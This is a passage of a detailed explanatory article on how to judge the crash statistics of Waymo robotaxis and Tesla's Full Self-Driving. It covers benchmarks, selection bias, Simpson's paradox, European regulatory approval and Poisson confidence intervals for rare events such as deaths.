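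| Treatment of unreported crashes | Adds them to the human count | Removes similar crashes from Waymo's count |
| Waymo and human rates per million miles | 0.67 and 3.77 | 1.28 and 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

The type of crash probably explains most of the gap. The institute found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries. An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, covering the company's first 7.1 million miles, showed the same pattern. It found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes driverless cars have.

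One likely reason is that other people cause most of Waymo's remaining crashes. In the institute's study, the Waymo car was stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged it a likely or possible main contributor in 10. A careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light, and such crashes often injure nobody. Waymo's own breakdown by crash type fits this explanation. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below.

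The close match between 81% and 82% is partly luck, since the underlying rates differ widely. The institute's rates for injury crashes were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both well under half of Waymo's figures. Waymo tries to count every injury crash for both its cars and human drivers, so it has to estimate how many human crashes went unreported. The institute tries to count only crashes that people would report, so it has to guess from crash descriptions which of Waymo's would qualify. An error in Waymo's estimate or the institute's guesses would affect only that organization's result. The two results together are therefore better evidence of a large reduction than either alone.

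### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, took part in two studies that count liability claims instead of using police reports. A liability claim is a request for an insurer to pay for damage or injury that the insured driver or company may be responsible for. The human benchmark comes from claims against ordinary drivers, adjusted by zip code to match where Waymo operates.

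Waymo summarizes two studies comparing its cars with human drivers. The earlier study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily injury claims, though that distance is short for judging injuries. The later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

These figures come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because a blameless driver usually faces no successful claim. But they are less independent than Swiss Re's name may suggest. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, co-wrote both papers, and Waymo published the larger one as a report. The studies are best read as a collaboration in which an insurer contributed data on human drivers that Waymo could not have produced alone.

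### Objections and replies

In January 2026, six months before the institute's study came out, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) brought together many of the doubts about Waymo's record. David Zipper, a transport-policy specialist at MIT, wrote it for Bloomberg after interviewing several independent researchers. The Argument soon replied with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which puts the reduction in serious crashes at 80% to 90% and calls Zipper's claim "completely wrong".

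**Waymo controls the data.** Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transport technology, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the files it publishes. They give the federal report number and Waymo's categories for every crash it counts, as well as Waymo's mileage and the human crash data for each cell of the map. A researcher can look up any of those crashes in NHTSA's database, reclassify it and recalculate the 82%. Most companies publish much less. But the files don't include video or sensor logs, so the researcher still depends on Waymo's account of what happened in each crash.

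Waymo's staff wrote the papers. Waymo responds to this concern by saying that the papers were peer reviewed, meaning that outside experts assessed them before a journal accepted them. Reviewers can catch a bad method, but they rarely check whether the data are true. The institute's study addresses the concern better because its researchers selected and judged the crashes themselves. The institute does have some ties to Waymo, through the RAVE checklist and a statement by its chief research officer, which Waymo displays under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The statement praises Waymo for releasing data but doesn't endorse its results.

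Waymo still reports its own miles, and the institute's study shares this weakness because it uses mileage from a Waymo paper. But the error would have to be huge to change the conclusion. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, 64 crashes would take about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have to have claimed three times the distance it really drove to hide a rate no better than that. To account for the whole 82% reduction, it would have to have claimed more than five times the true distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, and its results fit with Waymo's especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. However, a mix of crash types can't show how often crashes happen, so it supports the mileage figures only indirectly.

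People drive older cars than Waymo's, and newer cars have better brakes and more safety features. The larger Swiss Re study therefore included a second benchmark, limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so the age of the cars seems to explain very little of the difference.

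**Robotaxis drive many miles without a passenger.** When an empty car crashes, nobody inside can be hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. He is right that empty cars make the injury figures look better. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars.

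A rough estimate from the same numbers is that Waymo would have had about 29 crashes that caused harm, instead of 21, if its empty cars' crashes had caused harm as often as its occupied cars' did. Its rate would then have been about 66% below the human one instead of 75%, which is still a large gap, with unknown outcomes counted as injuries for both. Waymo's airbag figures are also useful here because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Some people would also count having fewer occupants at risk as a benefit of robotaxis, although it is not evidence of better driving.

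The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so the exclusion doesn't bias the result, but the 82% figure applies only to surface streets. Differences in speed limits on those streets may be a confounder. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slow city streets can have more crashes per mile than fast suburban ones, but those crashes tend to be less severe. Nobody has matching mileage by speed limit, so the size of any effect is unknown.

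**The average driver is a low standard.** Human crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a robotaxi safe, and that comparing it with how well a person could drive is equally legitimate. Waymo agrees that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be useful, but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is less helpful to a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive home or call a Waymo.

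**The software keeps changing.** Koopman suggests restarting the mileage count after each major update, because a bad one could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo pools its results across software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyze. Its fleet has grown so fast that more than four-fifths of its driverless miles date from 2025 or later, so very old software barely affects the total. But the average could still hide a recent fault for a while. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be the cause.

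**People help the cars remotely.** Cummings also argues that safety claims should come with information about this help. Waymo responds that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its remote-assistance program in line with industry practice. Waymo's crash rates cover the whole service, including the remote staff, which is what a passenger needs to know. However, those rates can't show how safely the software would drive without the remote staff.

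Zipper also argues that robotaxis could cause more crashes by increasing the amount of driving. In his example, cars that are 20% safer lead to 30% more driving, and crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. But a 20% improvement is far smaller than any these studies found for Waymo. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but that calculation is wrong. With an injury crash rate 82% lower, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes rose. If they mainly replaced train and bus trips, however, crashes could rise much sooner.

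Zipper's argument is strongest on deaths, which are so rare that Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers, as Waymo itself accepts. His broader claim, that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver, was already doubtful in January. The institute's study makes that claim very hard to defend for Waymo.

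*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for ride-hailing services such as Uber, who do much the same work on the same streets. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

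## When users choose where and when the system is used

A Waymo robotaxi drives the whole trip, so its crash rate includes both easy and difficult stretches. Drivers decide when to switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. If they prefer it on easy roads and take over when traffic gets complicated, its crash rate will be low even if it does nothing for safety. This is a selection effect in which driving difficulty is the confounder.

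In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on FSD as "10x safer", and its board chair repeated the claim that November. Tesla revised its method the same month and now claims seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Reuters found that Tesla sent the seven-times figure to Swedish regulators in April 2026, along with a claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. The 32,000 figure is based on the assumptions that a Tesla on FSD replaces every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each one is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

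### Tesla's method

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. The cars report these events automatically, and Tesla divides the number by the miles driven with FSD on.

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes (those after which at least one passenger vehicle needs towing) by the miles driven by all vehicles in the country. The federal sources don't split crashes between freeways and other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla uses the split from its own manually driven cars. It calculates the "US average" for minor collisions by multiplying the tow-away estimate by a ratio from those same cars, rather than by counting other drivers' minor collisions.

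Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting criteria, unreported crashes, sample size and the mix of vehicles could raise or lower the US average. It still calls the improvement with FSD "clear and undeniable".

### Faults in the comparison

Tesla compared its own severe crashes, those that set off an airbag, with a much broader group of crashes that required a tow, many of which set off no airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters in May 2026 using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. Tesla could have done this itself, because the federal data it used also record airbag deployments.

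Another problem with the ten-times figure was that it pooled FSD with Autopilot, an older Tesla system meant for freeways. Tesla has since removed Autopilot but kept the tow-away benchmark. If Benedetti's correction applies equally to the newer claim of seven times, that figure falls to a little over two.

Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most brands have features such as automatic emergency braking. According to Tesla's own data for North America in the first ten months of 2025, manually driven Teslas with such features had 0.51 airbag crashes per million miles, while old Teslas without them had 1.18. FSD played no part in this 2.3-fold difference, although the owners of old and new Teslas may also drive differently.

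Phil Koopman argued in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the relevant comparison is between modern Teslas with FSD on and off. On Tesla's freeway figures, that cut the advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8. (These corrections overlap and come from different data, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.)

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Koopman points out that people can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. However, a 30-second window includes some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. Tesla could publish the count under both rules but hasn't, so it is unknown how much the choice of window changes the count.

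**Lost telemetry.** A violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Tesla says poor cellular coverage and damage to the car may prevent it from capturing some events, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. Federal crash records don't depend on a car's modem, so the missing reports make Tesla look safer in any comparison with the US average. They should matter less when Tesla compares FSD with manual driving in its own cars, because both groups lose reports. But even if few airbag crashes go unreported, the missing ones could include many of the deaths.

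Tesla's executives compare FSD with human drivers, but every car using FSD also has a human driver. If FSD heads for a red light and the driver brakes, the trip ends without a crash and the miles still count in FSD's favor. Nobody knows how much of the result is due to the driver. As with Waymo's remote staff, users need the combined record, but it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

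### How easy miles can reverse a result

Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose manual driving has 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 5 in town, while assisted driving has 1.2 and 6. The crash rate is 20% higher with assistance in both places. But drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on freeways, compared with 40% of their manual miles.

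| | Crashes per million freeway miles | Crashes per million town miles | Share of miles on freeways | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 5 | 40% | 3.4 |
| Assisted | 1.2 | 6 | 90% | 1.68 |

The overall rates are 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 for manual driving and 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.68 for assisted driving. Assisted driving looks about twice as safe overall, even though its rate is higher in both conditions. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

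The solution is to compare the two on the same mix of roads, much as Waymo does when it reweights its human benchmark. If 40% of its miles were on freeways, the assisted system would have 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.08 crashes per million miles, 20% more than manual driving. This adjustment only corrects for recorded differences. If drivers also switch the system off in heavy rain, the comparison will still be biased on both freeways and town streets.

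### Autopilot's shrinking advantage

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, found a large effect of this kind in Tesla's older reports on Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023) covers July 2018 to March 2021, when Autopilot's crash rate appeared to be 43% lower than that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features. His results don't apply to today's FSD, which is a different system.

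Tesla had not published how miles were split between road types, so Goodall took the split from a study that tracked a small group of cars, mostly Teslas. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with about 30% of manual miles. In a separate study of 3,500 US drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. With those numbers, a system that had no effect on safety would have appeared 37% safer than manual driving. After Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%.

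He also estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11% in a comparison with the general public. Both adjustments relied on data from other sources, and the actual mix of roads could have been different. Tesla could have replaced his estimates with exact figures.

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, saying it had found duplicate crashes, crashes without an airbag deployment, and invalid mileage. Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) compares the old and new versions. Autopilot's rate changed by up to 13% in a quarter, but the change in the manual driving figures was harder to explain. Tesla had originally reported manual averages of 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without them. It then merged the two groups, and the new average was 71.3, which made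 Autopilot look better by comparison. A combined rate should fall between the rates of its parts, and this one should have been close to 48.7, since most drivers leave safety features on. Goodall considered several explanations but couldn't confirm any.

### The European dashboard

Tesla has since published much better evidence in *Article 39*, an online dashboard of eight studies. The dashboard is named after the EU procedure for approving technology that existing rules don't allow. According to Reuters, Tesla made it public in September 2026 and said it had shared it with regulators in April. It gives crash counts and miles, so readers can redo the calculations.

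The most useful study compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. It covers customers in North America from January to October 2025:

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD airbag crashes per million miles | Manual airbag crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
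| Main urban streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |
| All, as driven | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |
| All, with FSD reweighted to the manual road mix | | | 0.262 | 0.507 | 48% |

Teslas on FSD have fewer airbag crashes per mile than manually driven Teslas on every type of road, so this is not a case of Simpson's paradox, but the difference in road mix does exaggerate the benefit. Overall, manually driven Teslas have 2.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile as those on FSD, compared with 1.9 times as many when both have the same mix of roads.

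The comparison removes the tow-truck fault, because Tesla counts the same kind of crash in both groups. It also removes most of the difference in car age. Some difference remains because the FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, while the manual group also includes older cars.

The five-second rule alone could explain the whole remaining gap only if it led Tesla to wrongly exclude almost as many FSD crashes as the 382 it counted. That seems unlikely, but smaller errors could add up.

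The counts have had some outside checking. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including which crashes Tesla attributed to FSD. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* confirms that RDW checked how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics.

The main remaining weakness is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla states that it can't currently adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that the results are "not causal estimates". Suppose that freeway crashes are five times as likely per mile in difficult conditions, with or without FSD, and that such conditions account for 30% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles. If the crash rate in easy conditions is 1, manual driving would have a rate of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, and FSD would have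 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. FSD would appear 45% safer, the same reduction as in the table, even though it prevented no crashes. Drivers would have to be very selective to produce this result, and nobody has shown that they are. But milder selectivity, combined with differences in who buys FSD, could still account for a good part of the gap.

There is also some evidence in FSD's favor that easy miles don't readily explain. On main urban streets, its airbag crash rate fell 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate hardly changed. The freeway share of FSD miles also fell over that period, so drivers weren't shifting to the easiest roads. Better software is a plausible reason, although FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold and many of the drivers must have been new.

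Tesla's study of lane changes has a better comparison group because its manual lane changes come only from drivers with Hardware 4 cars who have opted in to FSD. On freeways, it found 8 minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% reduction. That figure calls for caution, since minor freeway collisions of all kinds were only 52% lower with FSD. Drivers may make the tightest merges manually. Tesla also doesn't explain how it classified lane changes that FSD started and the driver finished.

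### Evidence from European roads

The crash counts for FSD customers come from North America. Manually driven Teslas have 0.117 airbag crashes per million freeway miles in Europe, compared with 0.213 in North America. The European rate is 45% lower, which matches the apparent benefit of FSD on American freeways, so Americans using FSD on freeways crash about as often as Europeans driving Teslas by hand. Differences in roads, traffic and drivers can therefore be as large as the effect Tesla wants to measure, though this doesn't count against FSD.

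For Europe, Tesla had too few FSD miles from its test cars to compare crash rates, so it measured behaviors such as hard braking, fast cornering, honking and turn signal use instead. It compared its own trained test drivers with ordinary owners. Seven traffic-safety researchers criticized this design in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation. They considered honking and signaling poor indicators of crash risk and hard braking a better one, though its link to crashes is not well established. All seven said the study provides no evidence for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

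The honking figures are especially weak evidence. Tesla says it trains its test drivers to give the car as little input as possible, and only the driver can sound the horn. Drivers with those instructions would likely honk rarely, however well FSD drives.

Automatic emergency braking is more informative, because it activates when the car detects that a collision is imminent. In Europe it activated 70% to 97% less often with FSD on most types of road. On local streets it activated slightly more often, 683 times per million miles with FSD compared with 654 without. The local-street figure is based on only 37 activations, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison is also between trained drivers and ordinary ones.

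Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities. It divided each trip into tests, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, and counted a test as failed if the safety driver had to intervene. The car passed about 99% of some 233,000 tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. FSD did worst on bus lanes and stop signs, failing about 7% of the tests for each. The 2,267 failures average nearly four per trip of about 70 minutes, although one intervention might have counted in several tests. These results are useful evidence that FSD can handle unfamiliar European streets with a trained supervisor, but they also show how much it still relied on that supervisor.

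### What European regulators concluded

RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than 18 months of work that included over 1,000 test runs of its own. Its conclusion was far more modest than Tesla's advertising: FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", which RDW attributes to strict monitoring of the driver. This compares FSD with products such as Ford's BlueCruise, so it doesn't support a claim that FSD is seven times safer than a human driver.

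In April RDW had used stronger wording, calling FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. It published no data to support either version, and says that the law protects manufacturers' commercially sensitive information. The correspondence that Reuters obtained also shows that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the review less intensive. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence.

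RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. It says nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD have driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring, but RDW doesn't explain what counts as a relevant incident or how many of those kilometers were driven with FSD on.

Other European authorities have been less convinced. newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026) reports that Norway's roads administration called Tesla's statistics "self-produced" and said they were hard to reconcile with official accident data. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argued in a letter to ministers that independent research has found no added benefit from this kind of assistance over the crash-avoidance features already required in EU cars.

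Sweden has indicated that it may oppose EU-wide approval because of how FSD handles speed limits. Tesla's dashboard includes a study of 680 moments when its test cars were speeding, and in 98% of them the car was going no faster than the typical vehicle around it. But Tesla selected only moments when another vehicle was nearby, so the study can't show how FSD behaves on an empty road. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to let FSD exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

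EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's total to 12 states, according to Prior (2026). According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote could take place on December 15, and Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Data that would settle the question

Tesla could improve its crash comparison with data it already has. It could limit the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners use FSD, as it did for lane changes, and publish the results with both a five-second and a 30-second window. If it also gave independent researchers the time and place of each crash and a sample of ordinary trips, the researchers could match these to weather and traffic records, then compare the same drivers on the same roads at the same hours. Koopman suggests that Tesla use its insurance business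 to estimate injuries and deaths, which would help when a crash destroys the telemetry.

Even then, drivers might choose when to use FSD for reasons that no database records, such as feeling tired or being in a hurry. A randomized trial would solve this. Tesla could pick owners who don't have FSD, give a random half of them free access for a year, and count every serious crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. Random assignment would make the groups similar at the start, and it wouldn't matter whether FSD or the person was driving in the last five seconds before a crash. The researchers would need police and insurance records as well as telemetry.

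The effect would look smaller than in Tesla's current figures, because people would still do much of their driving by hand. If owners used FSD for driving that normally accounts for 30% of their airbag crashes, and it halved those crashes, their total would fall by 15%. At the current manual rate of 0.507 airbag crashes per million miles, and with 10,000 miles per car, a trial would need roughly 130,000 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. This is a large trial, but Tesla says it has over three million cars in the US, and it could switch FSD on remotely.

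The trial would measure what happens when people get FSD, including any crashes caused by drivers who pay less attention. To learn how much the driver's supervision contributes to safety, researchers would also need a record of every time a driver took over, with enough sensor data to simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't.

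## How much use is needed before a rate means anything

A randomized trial of FSD would need about 130,000 cars in each group because crashes that deploy an airbag are rare, and crash rates in smaller groups could easily differ by chance. The same problem affects any claim about a rare harm. A fleet that has driven a million miles without killing anyone may be very safe, or it may be no safer than average and not have driven far enough for a death to be likely.

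### The rule of three

The usual tool for this problem is the Poisson model. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If a fleet would average μ crashes over some distance, the probability that it has exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. For no crashes at all, this reduces to e^(−μ). A fleet that averages one crash per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, a 14% chance of driving 2 million, and a 5% chance of driving 3 million.

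If a company has seen no events in n miles, the rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate is r events per mile, the expected number of events is r × n, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when r × n is 3.0, so with any rate above 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

The rule works for any unit of use. If a tester reads 1,000 chatbot conversations and finds no dangerous replies, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 dangerous replies a day.

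When there have been some events, the Poisson model gives an exact 95% confidence interval instead:

| Events counted | 95% interval for the average number over the same use | Interval as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 3% to 557% |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 21% to 292% |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 48% to 184% |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 67% to 143% |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 81% to 122% |

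The precision of a rate depends on the number of events, so more miles help only by producing more events. The amount of human driving in the benchmark hardly matters once it is large. For example, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the confidence interval for its reduction in crash rate relative to human drivers barely changes whether the human data cover 100 million miles or trillions.

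### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of US traffic, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years. At the time, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

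The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

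Large improvements can be demonstrated with far less driving. Over 580 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would average 6.3 deaths. A fleet that cut deaths by 80% would average 1.3 and have an 87% chance of two or fewer, which would rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. More common harms require even less driving to assess. If a fleet had no reported injuries, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show with the same confidence that its injury rate was no higher than the human rate.

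### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over its 271.3 million driverless miles than its human benchmark predicts. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 against an expected 58. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

That range assumes the benchmark is right, but the benchmark would have to be very wrong to undo the result. If the true human figure were 29 crashes instead of 58, the reduction would still be between 70% and 98%. Waymo doesn't add an allowance for unreported crashes to this benchmark, so the doubts about that allowance don't apply. However, Waymo relies on police reports to classify these injuries, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. With only three crashes in the count, a few late reports could change the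 percentage noticeably.

The figures for individual cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had no serious-injury crashes in either. The benchmark predicts about 10 in Los Angeles, so luck is a very unlikely explanation there. In Atlanta it predicts only 1.9, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

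### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). That is one crash per 57,000 miles, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 34,000 to one per 105,000.

The headline compares this with one minor collision per 229,000 miles, Tesla's figure for the average driver. The gap is too wide to be chance, but the two figures count different things. The robotaxi total includes contacts at 1 and 2 mph. Tesla's example of a low-severity collision is one where the airbags nearly went off, so few of those contacts would have counted if a person had been driving. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the robotaxis are four times worse.

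*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, uses federal data to update the count to 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026. A safety monitor was in the front seat for 19 of them, and there was no monitor for the other 24. Tesla began removing the monitors in January, and the cars then drove nearly 2 million miles without them. The rate without monitors is therefore about one crash per 83,000 miles, with an interval from 56,000 to 130,000. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so these figures can't establish whether the robotaxis have become safer or more dangerous.

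Tesla's driverless crash rate more likely fell than rose after July, although Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than mileage. Motorhead bases this on the rise in driverless crashes from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. In July, however, Tesla's AI chief said the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), so roughly 1.6 million of the 2 million miles came later. Nine of the 24 crashes happened by the end of July, and 15 in the following two months.

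Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" was weak because it covered too few miles. Even taken at face value, zero incidents in 380,000 miles is consistent with a true rate as high as 7.9 per million miles, twice human drivers' rate of injury crashes of any kind in Waymo's benchmark. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable, because by Motorhead's count the cars had already had at least six driverless crashes.

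The injury figures are more encouraging for Tesla. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, a fleet would average about 6.5 injury crashes over 2 million miles and have only a 1% chance of one or none. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, that chance rises to 7%. However, the benchmark reflects the streets where Waymo drives, and Tesla's routes may be easier or harder.

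The blog also counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. Excluding those three from the 24 crashes would lower the rate by an eighth, which is much less than the uncertainty from chance.

Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its September launch. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver. Because the eight crashes come from two kinds of driving, calculating a useful rate requires the mileage for each.

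### A clean record in Europe

Tesla told European regulators that its test cars had driven more than 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3.8 such collisions per million miles.

Tesla's own data show that this bound rules out little. Manually driven Teslas in the US have 0.5 airbag crashes per million miles, about an eighth of the bound. On the test cars' mix of roads in Europe, owners driving modern Teslas by hand would have about 0.24 per million miles, or 0.2 over the whole distance, so they would have an 82% chance of no airbag crashes. Even if minor collisions count too, their chance of a clean record would be roughly even. A clean record is also easier for FSD to achieve than this comparison suggests, because Tesla's wording excludes collisions that the company attributes to something other than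 FSD. The clean record is good evidence against a gross defect, but it can't show that FSD is safer than Tesla's customers driving by hand.

A zero can also mean that nobody recorded the events. The same dashboard lists no minor collisions for older Teslas in 70 million miles of North American freeway driving, with a confidence interval reaching only 0.053 per million miles. Those cars had 45 airbag crashes over that distance. Tesla explains in a note that these cars don't record minor collisions, so the interval is meaningless.

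### Deaths

Waymo's total mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million, but that alone doesn't show how its death rate compares with the human rate. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category, so at most about three of its classified crashes were fatal. If none were, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the 2013 human rate. If one person died, the bound is 1.7. This is why Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately.

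The mileage makes it unlikely that Waymo is many times deadlier than the average driver. Three deaths would put its rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, with an upper bound of 2.9. The large fall in serious-injury crashes is also a reason to expect fewer deaths, though not necessarily by the same percentage. The national rate is a rough benchmark. It includes freeways, motorcycles and trucks, and it counts each death once, whereas Waymo's method would count a fatal two-car crash once for each car.

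FSD has enough miles but lacks usable public data on deaths. Customers had driven about 6.5 billion miles with it when Tesla prepared its European dashboard. Over that distance, US traffic at the 2013 rate would kill about 70 people. By RAND's formula, just over a billion miles should be enough to detect a halving of the death rate. But Tesla's published comparisons use airbag crashes and minor collisions rather than deaths. Federal records include fatal crashes, and Hill and Parkinson reported three more in November, but the system involved is described as "Autopilot or FSD", so an outsider can't match such deaths to FSD's miles. Even with a complete count, drivers' choices about when to use FSD would bias the comparison.

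### What the formula leaves out

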